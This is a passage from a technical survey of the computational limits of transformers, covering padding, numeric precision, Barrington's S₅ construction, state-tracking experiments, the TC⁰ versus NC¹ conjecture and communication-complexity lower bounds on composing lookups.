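∃i ∃j (i < j ∧ Q₁(i) ∧ Q₀(j)).

It has two variables, so the model needs n² blank tokens, one for each pair (i, j), which makes nine for the input 010. Each blank token computes its pair from its position, using a quotient and a remainder. One head then fetches the symbol at position i, and another fetches the symbol at position j. This retrieval is exact because the model represents position z by the direction of the vector (z, 1, −z, −1), which makes the score highest at the matching position. A feed-forward network then checks the condition in brackets, which on 010 is true only for the pair (2, 3).

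Each quantifier then takes one layer. For "there is a j", each blank token averages the truth values of all blank tokens with the same i, and the result is true if the average is above zero. The next layer does the same over all i. For a majority quantifier, the model compares the average with one half instead of zero.

On an input of n tokens, a formula with k variables needs nᵏ blank tokens, and formulas with majority quantifiers cover all of uniform TC⁰. The result is exact, but a formula with three variables would require a billion blank tokens on an input of 1,000 tokens. Padding adds no serial steps, so the model stays inside TC⁰ with any polynomial number of blank tokens.

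Without padding, some transformers cannot recognize even the simple language 0ⁿ1ⁿ, which TC⁰ circuits can. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) proves this for fixed-precision models without a mask. Suppose that the position encodings repeat every M positions, as sines and cosines with rational frequencies do for a suitable M. In the string of M 0s followed by M 1s, the first 0 and the first 1 are M positions apart, so they have the same position encoding. Swapping them leaves the model with the same collection of input vectors, and since it has no other information about order, it gives the same answer. But the new string starts with a 1, so it is not in the language. A causal mask gives the model information about token order and removes this particular obstacle.

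### How precision decides the class

The proof of the ceiling lets the number of bits grow with log n, which is enough to store a count, but a constant number of bits may be too few. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) uses a format in which each number has p bits before the binary point and p after it. The model adds from left to right, rounds after every addition, and replaces any result that is too large with the largest available number, which is 3.75 when p = 2. Adding a long row of 1s then gives 1, 2, 3, 3.75, 3.75 and so on, so the total distinguishes counts from zero to three but is the same for every count of four or more.

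Such a running total is a weak finite automaton. Adding the same number to two totals never reverses their order. Repeating the same series of additions therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops changing, and can never make it alternate between two values, as a parity counter must. The automaton thus recognizes only star-free languages, which lie in AC⁰. London and Kanade proved that the whole constant-precision transformer is in AC⁰, even if its width grows with log n.

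The timing of rounding matters as much as the number of bits. Suppose the model adds exactly and rounds only the final sum. If each 1 counts as +1 and each 0 as −1, a string of 501 1s and 500 0s sums to 1, and a string of 500 1s and 501 0s sums to −1. Clipping a large sum does not change its sign, so a few bits are now enough for MAJORITY, which is outside AC⁰. Chiang assumes exact sums for this kind of calculation and notes that other researchers argue for rounding at every step.

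The length at which counting breaks down on real hardware varies greatly between number formats, even though having a fixed number of bits seems to place them all on the AC⁰ side. If a program keeps adding 1 in bfloat16, the total stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. In 32-bit floating point, it stops at 16,777,216. A model that stores its sums in 32 bits can therefore count every token of a million-token input, and over that range the log-precision theorems describe it better than the constant-precision ones.

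London and Kanade also showed that adding polynomially many blank tokens makes the model match AC⁰ exactly with constant precision and TC⁰ exactly with log precision. Their construction copies a circuit into the model, using some blank tokens as gates and others as wires, and storing the wiring diagram in the position encodings. Two layers simulate one level of the circuit. In the first, each wire token copies the value of the gate it comes from. In the second, each gate token sums the values on its incoming wires, and the feed-forward network compares the sum with a threshold. An OR gate only needs to detect whether the sum is above zero, so a total that stops at 3.75 is enough, but a majority gate needs the actual count and therefore log precision.

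At constant precision, padding is necessary for this, because a circuit of size proportional to nᵏ, for some fixed k, can simulate an unpadded transformer on inputs of length n, and some tasks in AC⁰ require larger circuits. This proof allows the transformer to have unrelated weights for each input length. For models that a simple procedure can generate from n, London and Kanade proved a weaker result, which separates no padding from more than polynomial padding and holds only at a fixed depth.

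They also found that two-layer transformers with a causal mask learned PARITY with blank tokens but not without them. Their separation theorem does not explain this result, because it concerns constant precision, where transformers cannot compute PARITY even with blank tokens. The blank tokens may simply have made a solution easier to find.

In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) checked which other choices matter once a model has polynomial padding. Their results hold for both softmax and average-hard attention, with a constant number of layers.

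| Bits per number | Width | Languages recognised |
|---|---|---|
| constant | at least proportional to log n | AC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | constant or more | TC⁰ |
| polynomial in n | constant or more | TC⁰ |

The model needs at least about log n bits per token in total to give each position its own label. A model with constant precision and logarithmic width has as many bits per token as one with logarithmic precision and constant width, but it recognises fewer languages. Its wide vector can hold many totals, but the low precision limits each total to the same small maximum. Once precision is logarithmic, adding more precision or width does not let the model recognise any more languages.

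The two kinds of attention coincide here because softmax can simulate average-hard attention exactly at log precision. Unequal scores differ by at least some minimum amount that depends on n. If the temperature also depends on n and is low enough, all weights except those of the top-scoring tokens round to zero.

### A single bit

Classes such as AC⁰ and TC⁰ are too coarse to distinguish 8-bit from 7-bit precision. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) proved that for every p, there is a task that a one-layer softmax transformer with fixed-point numbers can compute with p bits of precision but not with p − 1, whatever its weights. The task is to decide whether two strings of about 2p bits are equal. The construction uses the numerator of the softmax average to compare the first halves of the strings and the denominator to compare the second halves.

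They suggest this explains why models lose accuracy under quantisation, which means storing and processing numbers with fewer bits to save computation. In one study they cite, the average score of the language model BERT on a set of language tasks fell from 84.06% to 79.61% with 8-bit numbers, and as low as 33.11% with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The theorem only weakly supports that explanation, because it covers a single layer and a specially designed encoding of the input, and a deeper model could compare the strings piece by piece. Further training at the lower precision can also sometimes recover the lost accuracy. In those cases, the smaller number of bits was sufficient, and the accuracy was lost because the weights were not suited to it.

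### What uniform averaging costs

C-RASP counts by averaging uniformly, and it has no counterpart to a query that picks out a matching key. Lin and Barcelo regard average-hard attention with only uniform layers as a promising approximation of softmax transformers. Retrieval is where this approximation becomes expensive. Altabaa and colleagues constructed a family of tasks, one for each m, in which the model must retrieve information by matching a query with a key. They compared what three kinds of model need, up to constant factors:

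| Model | What it needs |
|---|---|
| C-RASP program | size of at least 2ᵐ/m |
| Transformer with uniform attention, D layers and p-bit numbers | width of at least 2ᵐ/(D(p + m)) |
| One softmax head | width of at most m |

To see where the exponential comes from, suppose the keys are m-bit strings, each of the 2ᵐ keys has a one-bit value, and the query comes last. A softmax head can store each key as m entries of +1 or −1. The query's dot product is then m with the matching key and at most m − 2 with any other, so suitably scaled scores put most of the weight on the matching token.

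A prefix count cannot depend on the query in this way. C-RASP lets a program count the positions whose key equals the current query, but this is shorthand for making a separate count for each possible key and selecting one. A different way of counting cannot reduce the number of counts much. The final position must be able to answer every possible query, so the counts together must preserve 2ᵐ bits of information. Each count goes up to about 2ᵐ and so holds about m bits, which means the program needs at least 2ᵐ/m counts.

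For any fixed m, a C-RASP program for the task exists, so the usual theoretical test of whether some program works at every input length doesn't capture the difference in required model size. How much this difference matters in practice depends on key length. With 17-bit keys, enough to label every token in a vocabulary of 131,072, a uniform-attention model with 32 layers and 16-bit numbers needs a width of about 124 according to the formula, which is easily within reach for a large model. With 30-bit keys, it needs about 730,000. Altabaa and colleagues also trained softmax and uniform-attention transformers on these tasks and found the same gap.

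## Tracking state through many steps: limits that rest on a conjecture

The threshold-circuit bound rules out only tasks outside TC⁰, and nobody has proved that the S₅ word problem is outside TC⁰. But David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is at least as hard as every other task in NC¹. His proof turns logical formulas into lists of rearrangements.

### Computing with five objects

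Let α move each of five objects one place to the right, and the last one to the front. Let β move the objects in places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to places 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. For two input bits x and y, Barrington's method gives a list of four steps. Each step depends on one of the bits and does nothing if that bit is 0. The table shows the effect on the order ABCDE.

| Step | Order if x = 1 and y = 1 | Order if x = 1 and y = 0 |
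|---|---|---|
| Do α if x is 1 | EABCD | EABCD |
| Do β if y is 1 | ACEDB | EABCD |
| Undo α if x is 1 | CEDBA | ABCDE |
| Undo β if y is 1 | DCAEB | ABCDE |

If only y is 1, the list does β and then undoes it. The objects therefore end up out of order only when both bits are 1, so the list computes x AND y. This works because α followed by β gives a different result from β followed by α.

In the final order, DCAEB, all five objects have moved around a single cycle, from place 1 to 3 to 2 to 5 to 4 and back to 1. Since α and β are also cycles through all five places, the whole list can replace either one in a longer list, once we renumber the places. To compute the AND of two ANDs, we replace each of the four steps with a list of four, which makes 16 steps. For NOT, we add a step that always reverses the cycle, so the objects are in order when the bit is 1 and out of order when it is 0. We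 can merge this step with the one before it. We can then build OR from AND and NOT.

A circuit with d levels of two-input gates can be converted into a list of at most 4ᵈ steps. For a 1,024-bit input and a ten-level circuit, that is at most about a million steps, the square of the input length. For any NC¹ circuit the length is polynomial, because the depth grows only with log n. Each step depends on one input bit, so writing out the list takes almost no work. A constant-depth method for the S₅ problem would therefore give a constant-depth method for everything in NC¹. Since the S₅ problem is also in NC¹, theorists call it complete for that class.

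PARITY is the same kind of problem with two objects, which swap places at every 1. With two objects the order of the steps makes no difference, so the four-step list always ends where it began and cannot compute AND. With three objects the trick works once but fails when nested twice, with four it fails at the third level, and with five it works at every level. A 1987 theorem by Alexander Razborov proves that PARITY is easier, which the failure of one trick does not. By that theorem, constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute MAJORITY even if they have parity gates. MAJORITY is in NC¹, so PARITY is not complete for NC¹, at least if AC⁰ circuits must translate between tasks.

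Three objects are easier to track because counting is enough. If they sit at the corners of a triangle, every rearrangement is a rotation, possibly combined with a flip. One round of counting determines whether the number of flips so far is even or odd, which determines whether each rotation acts forwards or backwards. A second round adds up the rotations and takes the remainder after dividing by 3. Four objects need a few more rounds, but the number of rounds does not grow with the length of the list. The word problems for three and four objects, S₃ and S₄, are therefore in TC⁰.

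### Variables, chess, formulas and graphs

A program with five variables encodes the S₅ problem directly, because the Python line `a, b = b, a` swaps two values and any rearrangement of five values takes at most ten swaps of neighbours. In Barrington's lists, either every object returns to its place or every object moves, so reporting the final value of one variable is enough to tell which happened.

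Chess can encode the problem too, if the notation gives only the start and end square of each move. In one example, a white queen and four white rooks stand on a1 to e1 in any order, with white pawns on a3 to f3 and the black king in the far corner. The moves a1a2, b1a1, a2b2 and b2b1 swap the first two pieces, whichever they are, while Black moves its king back and forth. A series of such swaps can produce any rearrangement of the five pieces. All the moves are legal, apart from the rules that end long games in a draw, and finding the queen at the end requires solving the S₅ problem. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal gave chess in this notation, running code and following characters through a story as examples of state tracking.

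Boolean formula evaluation is the task of computing the value of a formula such as (1 AND NOT 0) OR 0. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that this problem is also complete for NC¹. One half of the proof is easy, because an NC¹ circuit unfolds into a formula of polynomial size. The harder half is showing that a circuit of logarithmic depth can evaluate a formula even when its brackets nest much deeper than that.

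Graph reachability is the task of deciding whether a path of arrows leads from one point to another. A graph can encode a list of 100 rearrangements of five objects as 101 rows of five points, with five arrows from each row to the next showing where each object goes. The first object returns to its place exactly when a path leads from the first point of the top row to the first point of the bottom row. Reachability may be even harder than the S₅ problem, because it is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine with logarithmic memory can solve. NL contains NC¹ and may be larger.

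### If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ

The limit on state tracking rests on two proved facts and the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision computes only tasks in TC⁰, and the S₅ word problem is in TC⁰ only if TC⁰ = NC¹. So if the conjecture is true, no such transformer solves the S₅ word problem at every input length in one forward pass. The same holds for Boolean formula evaluation and graph reachability. Each transformer must then fail at infinitely many lengths, because if it failed at only finitely many, a TC⁰ circuit family could handle those lengths with lookup tables. The argument doesn't show at what length a transformer first fails.

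A slightly stronger conjecture, that even non-uniform TC⁰ circuits cannot solve everything in NC¹, implies that errors on S₅ are common. Any list of rearrangements g₁, …, gₙ can be disguised by drawing random rearrangements r₁, …, rₙ, replacing g₁ with g₁ followed by r₁, and replacing each later gᵢ with the single rearrangement that undoes rᵢ₋₁, does gᵢ, and then does rᵢ. The new list is completely random, but it has the same overall effect as the original list followed by rₙ, which is easy to undo. A model that found the overall effect of 51% of random lists would therefore be right on 51% of the disguised copies of any list, and a majority vote over enough copies would give the right answer every time. Threshold gates can compute that vote at constant depth, so under this conjecture no fixed transformer can keep its accuracy on random lists above 51% at every length.

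Proving these limits without the conjecture would be very hard. Hahn noted that a proof that soft attention cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would separate NC¹ from a class of threshold circuits. For models with padding, the difficulty arises because transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve every problem in TC⁰, so any task that none of them can solve is outside TC⁰.

If the conjecture were false, the S₅ problem would have threshold circuits of some fixed depth, say 12. By Barrington's translation, so would every task in NC¹, including tasks in TC⁰ whose best known circuits have a thousand levels. It would be strange if all constant-depth threshold circuits could be reduced to a single depth, and this is one reason to believe the conjecture, although nobody has proved such a reduction impossible.

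### What trained models track

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained networks on three word problems, each with 60 possible states. In the first, the order of the steps doesn't matter. The second combines a counter that goes up to five with the even rearrangements of four objects, which are those made from an even number of swaps. Order matters in this problem, but it is still in TC⁰. The third is A₅, the even rearrangements of five objects, which is complete for NC¹, like S₅. Transformers needed more layers to handle longer lists on A₅, as one would expect from the conjecture, but they also needed more layers on the second problem, where a constant-depth solution exists. A one-layer recurrent network learned all three.

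In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas found that language models solve such tasks in two ways. Some models merged neighbouring rearrangements step by step, as in the tree that puts the S₅ problem in NC¹. Others first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd, then used merging to find the rest.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) trained four-layer transformers of width 256 to predict the state after each step of random 100-step sequences. On a simple counter with eight states, where order does not matter, a model was right 99.26% of the time. When order mattered, the models were usually accurate for only the first few steps. After that, they tracked only what can be worked out without knowing the order of the steps. For S₃, S₄ and S₅, this is whether the rearrangement is even or odd. For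 A₄, the even rearrangements of four objects, it narrows the 12 states to four, and for A₅ it gives no information about the state.

| Task | States | In TC⁰? | States left if order is ignored | Exact accuracy when the class is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₃ | 6 | yes | 3 | 33% |
| A₄ | 12 | yes | 4 | 25% |
| S₄ | 24 | yes | 12 | 8.3% |
| A₅ | 60 | only if TC⁰ = NC¹ | 60 | 1.7% |
| S₅ | 120 | only if TC⁰ = NC¹ | 60 | 1.7% |

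These accuracies are for steps 17 to 100, and they match the rate expected from guessing among the states in the right class. On A₄, for example, a model picked the right class 99.96% of the time but the right state only 24.98% of the time. Zhang and Li proved that, by step 17, a predictor that ignores order cannot beat the guessing rate by even one percentage point. Once the models had stopped tracking the exact state, shuffling the earlier steps changed their predictions very little.

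The table is weak evidence that the conjectured limit caused any of the failures, because the models failed in the same way on tasks inside TC⁰ and on tasks that are probably outside it. Four layers may be too few for S₄ at 100 steps, even though some fixed number is enough. But training is at least part of the problem. A three-layer transformer with a width of 512, trained only on odd rearrangements of four objects, learned to sort the 24 states into six classes that depend on the order of the rearrangements. It almost always identified the class correctly for the first 20 steps, and did so 72% of the time at step 100. So a small transformer can represent more than most of these models learned. More training did not help much, and an S₄ model was still accurate only for the first nine steps after five million updates.

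Recurrent networks of similar size did better. All six that Zhang and Li trained on A₅ with suitable learning rates came close to perfect tracking, though one later lost the ability. Each first went through a stage in which it tracked the positions of two of the five objects but not the arrangement of the other three. This left three possible states, and accuracy was about one third. Zhang and Li never found this partial tracking in standard transformers. The recurrent networks carried the information forward from step to step. When Zhang and Li copied a few components of the internal state from one sequence into another, 90.0% to 99.9% of the following predictions fitted the copied positions.

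### The conjecture in late 2026

*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems that its maintainers last checked on 10 August 2026, lists the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as open. No proof in either direction appears to have been published by early December. The entry describes a gap that looks small on paper. In 2010, Eric Allender and Michal Koucký proved that the classes would be separated if threshold circuits of every constant depth needed at least n^(1+ε) wires to evaluate Boolean formulas, with the same ε above zero for every depth. The best bound of this kind, proved by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks in 1997, is that a threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1+1/2.41ᵈ) wires to compute PARITY. The exponent is 1.17 at depth 2 and 1.012 at depth 5, and it approaches 1 as the depth grows, so no single ε works for every depth. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell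 showed in 2019 that bounds of this form would also separate the classes if they were proved for an NC¹-complete problem and held for every constant above 1 in place of 2.41.

A common way to prove circuit limits may not work for TC⁰. Such proofs use an easily tested property that most random functions have but no function with small circuits has. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions in TC⁰ that should be indistinguishable from random ones. If they are, then by an argument of Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich, no proof of this type can show that a task lies outside TC⁰.

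AI systems have settled several related questions since August. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. One proves that a machine with logarithmic memory can compute nothing more with randomness than without it. That result concerns classes that contain NC¹, so it does not separate NC¹ from TC⁰.

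In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that build polynomials by addition and multiplication. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs, needs algebraic circuits larger than any polynomial in n. Unlike Boolean circuits, these circuits cannot work on the individual bits of a number, and Fortnow notes that the theorem does not imply even the corresponding Boolean separation. The method may still matter. Aaronson points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs end with diagonalisation, constructing a function that differs from everything in a class, which should let them avoid the Razborov–Rudich obstacle.

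Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that OpenAI's AI also proved the first lower bound for general Boolean circuits that grows faster than the input length n. Under this bound, deciding whether all items in a list are different takes circuits of size at least n times a power of log n. This leaves the TC⁰ question open, because the bound is less than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0, and the task is in AC⁰ anyway, since a circuit can compare all pairs at once.

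The events of October also give reason to hold the conjecture less firmly. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) presents notes from two years earlier on why theorists believed three hypotheses about how hard certain problems are. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. AI systems then refuted all three hypotheses within about a month. The belief that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ rests partly on the same kind of evidence.

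### What the refuted hypotheses supported

One of the three was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its stronger version, SETH, was refuted with it. The limits on what transformers can express don't depend on either. The restriction argument, the dilution bounds, the threshold-circuit ceiling and Barrington's theorem are unconditional, and the inference about S₅ assumes only TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. But several limits on how fast a computer can run a transformer did depend on SETH.

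SETH concerned k-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each mentioning at most k variables. According to SETH, for every ε above zero there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm that takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) steps for any fixed k. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so both hypotheses are false.

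SETH applies to attention because k-SAT can be restated as a problem about pairs of vectors. The variables of a 40-variable formula can be split into two halves of 20, each with about a million possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per clause, 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if not. Two half-settings together satisfy the formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both vectors, that is, when their dot product is zero. An algorithm that found such an orthogonal pair among N vectors in substantially fewer than N² steps would therefore beat exhaustive search for k-SAT. An attention head that takes one set of vectors as queries and the other as keys has to compare the same pairs, so a fast algorithm for attention would also refute SETH.

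Josh Alman and Zhao Song used SETH in this way to show that even approximating attention takes nearly N² time on N tokens once the vectors have about log N entries and the entries are large enough. Alman and Hantao Yu used similar assumptions to show that faster substitutes for attention cannot capture all the pairwise relations between tokens. These bounds have lost their support but could still be true. The translation only goes from k-SAT to vectors, so a faster k-SAT algorithm does not give a faster way to compute attention. The assumption about orthogonal vectors could also be true without SETH, and Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, does not list it among the refuted hypotheses.

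The new algorithm also has no practical use at present. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits into a computer.

Another of the three refuted hypotheses was about 3SUM, the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. It held that no algorithm can solve 3SUM in substantially fewer than n² steps, but Anthropic's algorithm takes about n^1.9992. A separate conjecture is that a transformer must grow polynomially with the input to solve 3SUM. This conjecture never depended on the refuted hypothesis, because even a very small transformer takes about n² steps to run, so one that solved 3SUM would not have contradicted that hypothesis.

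In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended the time bounds from a single head to whole transformers. They showed that computing L layers of H heads takes essentially as long as computing the heads one at a time, under assumptions that differ for narrow and wide models.

For narrow models, whose width grows only like log N, they show that the time must be close to LHN² if either SETH or the 3-OV hypothesis is true. The 3-OV hypothesis is that finding three orthogonal vectors among n takes about n³ steps, where three vectors are orthogonal if no entry is 1 in all of them. In the proof, each of the LH heads stores one vector c in its weights, while the tokens supply a query vector a and a key vector b. The score is minus the number of entries where a, b and c are all 1, so it reaches its maximum of zero only for an orthogonal triple. An extra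 token always scores zero and has the value 2, while all other tokens have the value 1. With average-hard attention, the head returns 2 if no b forms an orthogonal triple with a and c, and at most 1.5 if one does. One run of the transformer thus checks all LHN² triples. The theorem still holds if the 3-OV hypothesis is true, but SETH is no longer a reason to believe that hypothesis.

For models whose width equals the input length, Saha and colleagues prove, without either hypothesis, that computing the transformer takes about LHN^ω arithmetic operations if ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is greater than 2. Their model of computation also allows exponentials and logarithms. When they wrote, it was not yet known whether ω exceeded 2. Faisal reports that OpenAI's AI proved in November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4, in the same paper that contains the bound for lists with distinct items.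 The lower bound for wide models is therefore about LHN^2.25 operations and no longer depends on a conjecture.

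## Composing lookups: limits from how little information attention can carry

The limits on state tracking rest on a conjecture about circuits. Another family of proofs needs no conjecture, because it only counts the bits that attention can carry from one part of the input to another. These proofs also apply to some tasks that are easy for circuits. AC⁰ circuits can look up the item at a given position in a list (*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), so they can also do any fixed number of lookups in a row. The circuit limits therefore don't rule out a transformer answering "who is the mother of Ana's teacher?" in one pass, but a narrow transformer with too few layers cannot do it if the lists of teachers and mothers are long enough.

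### Counting the bits between two players

In communication complexity, two players, Alice and Bob, each hold part of an input and want to compute something that depends on both parts. They can do unlimited computation, and only the bits they exchange count. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the communication complexity of a task as the number of bits that the best procedure needs in the worst case.

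Suppose Alice holds a list of 1,000 bits, and Bob holds a position and wants to know the bit there. If Bob speaks first, he names the position in 10 bits and Alice replies with one, for a total of 11. If only Alice may speak, she has to send all 1,000 bits. With 999 bits, she would have 2⁹⁹⁹ messages for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, so two different lists would share a message. If Bob's position is where those lists differ, he would give the same answer for both and be wrong for one of them.

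### One layer as a short conversation

Now let Alice and Bob divide the tokens of a prompt between them, with the last token on Bob's side. In soft attention, each head gives the last token the vector

(A + B) / (A′ + B′).

Here A is the sum of the value vectors of Alice's tokens, each multiplied by the exponential of its score. A′ is the sum of the exponentials alone, which the head needs to normalise its weights. B and B′ are the same sums for Bob's tokens. If Alice knows the last token's query, she can compute A and A′ for every head and send them, and Bob can then work out the layer's output. With H heads, d entries in each head's value vectors and p bits per number, her message has

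H(d + 1)p

bits, or roughly Hdp, however many tokens she holds. A layer with 96 heads, 128 entries per head and 16-bit numbers, which are the dimensions of GPT-3, needs 198,144 bits, about 25 kilobytes. The feed-forward network works on one token at a time and adds nothing to the message, so these proofs allow it to compute any function at all.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, used this to derive a limit on function composition. Suppose a prompt lists the teacher and the mother of each of n people, then asks for the mother of Ana's teacher. The model must answer at the token "Ana". Two layers can do this. The first matches "Ana" to Ana's entry in the list of teachers and retrieves "Ben". The second matches "Ben" to Ben's entry in the list of mothers and retrieves "Carla".

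A single layer must collect information about teachers and mothers at the same time. The query at "Ana" depends only on that token and its position, so the sums it gathers from the list of mothers are the same whoever Ana's teacher is. Since the teacher could be anyone, those sums must be enough to recover anybody's mother. There are nⁿ possible lists of mothers, so telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits.

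Peng and colleagues make this precise with three players. Xavier holds the question, Grace the teachers and Faye the mothers. Grace and Faye both know that the question is about Ana, but they can't talk to each other. Even if Grace tells Xavier everything, Faye has to send n log₂ n bits, because she does not know who Ana's teacher is. A layer that solved the task would let her do it in H(d + 1)p bits, so a single layer must fail whenever

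H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

If the message falls short by R bits, the layer is wrong on at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of random lists and questions. For a layer of GPT-3's size, the message falls short above about 14,350 people, and with 100,000 people at least 29% of the layer's answers are wrong. A real layer probably does worse. Peng and colleagues point out that the proof lets the players use any code, while attention can only send weighted sums.

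The same argument can apply to what looks like a single lookup. Suppose a prompt lists the birthplaces of famous people and ends with "where was Einstein born?" If the answer must come at the final token, which does not contain the name, the layer has to both identify the person and look up the birthplace.

Peng and colleagues present this weakness as a possible root cause of hallucinations. They cite a model that gave the wrong birthday for Chopin's father even though the prompt named him and gave his date of birth. The theorem can't explain that mistake, because two facts are far below the threshold and the bound does not apply to language models, which have many layers.

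### Pairs, triples and repeated phrases

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, used the same kind of counting to compare relations between two tokens with relations among three. In pair matching, the model receives a list of whole numbers and must report, for each one, whether it and some number in the list add up to a multiple of a fixed number M.

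One head can do this by turning numbers into angles. The query of the number x points at 360x/M degrees, and its key points at minus that angle. With M = 10, the query of 3 points at 108° and the key of 7 at −252°, which is the same direction. A query and a key point in the same direction only if their numbers add up to a multiple of M. If the scores are large enough, a match receives nearly all the weight. When there is no match, an extra token whose score is slightly lower than a match's receives it instead.

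In triple matching, the task is to decide whether two numbers from the list can be added to the given one to make a multiple of M. Sanford and colleagues proved that, for an input of N numbers, a single layer can do this only if Hdp is at least about N/log log N. Their proof uses the disjointness problem, in which Alice and Bob each hold a set of items and want to know whether the sets overlap. With n possible items, they need to exchange about n bits to find out.

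For example, suppose M = 1,000 and the first number in the list is 1. Alice writes 10i for each item i in her set, and Bob writes 999 − 10i for each item i in his. If Alice has items 2 and 5, she writes 20 and 50. If Bob has items 3 and 5, he writes 969 and 949. The shared item gives 1 + 50 + 949 = 1,000, and no other two numbers add up with the first to a multiple of 1,000. The layer's output at the first number therefore reveals whether the sets overlap, and Alice needs to send only about Hdp bits to compute it. This argument doesn't apply to pair matching, because any match for the first number is held by a single player, who can report it with one bit.

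It is unclear whether language ever requires matching triples in this pure form. Sanford and colleagues suggest that a model can use clues in the words to relate a subject, a verb and an object through pairs, even though this looks like a three-way task. They showed that transformers can efficiently solve versions of triple matching that include such clues.

A more familiar task is continuing a repeated phrase. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, a head that predicts "Potter" is called an induction head. Two layers can do this. In the first, each token copies the token before it, so "Potter" also holds "Harry". In the second, the latest "Harry" attends to the token that holds a copy of "Harry", which is "Potter". *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) shows that one head per layer is enough, without a feed-forward network. The first layer can select tokens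 by relative position alone, and the second by content alone.

In a single layer, the key of "Potter" contains no information about the word before it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be to solve this task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) summarises the result as requiring the one-layer transformer's size to grow at least in proportion to the sequence length.

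The example of Alice's list and Bob's position shows why. Let Alice's n bits fill every second place in the sequence. Bob puts a marker before the bit he wants and blanks before the others, and the sequence ends with another marker. The correct next token is the bit Bob wants. The last token is always the same, so Alice knows its query and can send her sums without hearing from Bob. Only she sends anything, so Hdp must be at least about n. A layer of GPT-3's size therefore cannot do this task on sequences longer than about 400,000 tokens. If Alice's tokens come from a vocabulary of 131,072, each holds 17 bits instead of one, and the limit falls to about 23,000 tokens.

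In earlier experiments that the paper cites, two-layer transformers learned the task, while one-layer transformers were difficult to train on it. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that, for any k, two layers are still enough if the model must match the last k tokens instead of just the last one. An earlier construction with one head per layer used three layers.

### Several layers

The argument fails at the second layer, where each of Alice's tokens may already depend on Bob's. She then needs about Hdp bits from Bob for each token she holds before she can compute her sums. If she holds many tokens, Bob could send her his whole input in that many bits. For deeper models, Peng and colleagues could only give limits that depend on unproved conjectures about memory.

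In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional limit for any constant number of layers. It applies to decoders, which are transformers with a causal mask.

Their task is a chain of lookups in which each step also needs a piece of information from the end of the prompt. A two-step example is "who employed Ana's teacher in 1998?" The prompt begins with a huge table of everybody's employer in every year, followed by a smaller table of teachers, the name "Ana", and the year. Three layers can solve this at the last token. The first retrieves "Ana", the second retrieves her teacher, "Ben", and the third retrieves Ben's employer in 1998.

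Earlier tokens can't do enough of this work in advance. In the first layer, the entry "Ana: Ben" can attend to the employer table, but the entry comes before the year, so it would have to fetch Ben's employers for all years. With enough years, those employers don't fit into its vector. In general, the prompt has L tables, each much larger than the one after it, and the last token holds L − 1 extra items like the year. A decoder with L + 1 layers solves the task with one lookup per layer, and its width and precision only need to grow like powers of log n, where n is the length of the prompt.

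To show that L layers are not enough, Chen and colleagues describe the model as a conversation among L + 2 players. A separate player holds each table, another holds the starting name, and another holds the last token. In each of L epochs, one per layer, every player sends everything it knows to the players whose tokens come earlier in the prompt. Those players reply with at most 2Hdp bits for each token the sender holds, then forget what they were sent, which represents the causal mask. The sizes of the tables matter because a player with a table as large as its neighbour's could receive the neighbour's whole table in one reply.

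For the employer question with two layers, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Group all possible teacher tables by the messages that their holder would send to the last player in the first epoch, for every possible year. There are far fewer messages than tables, so some group is very large. Choose tables from this group that between them name many different teachers.
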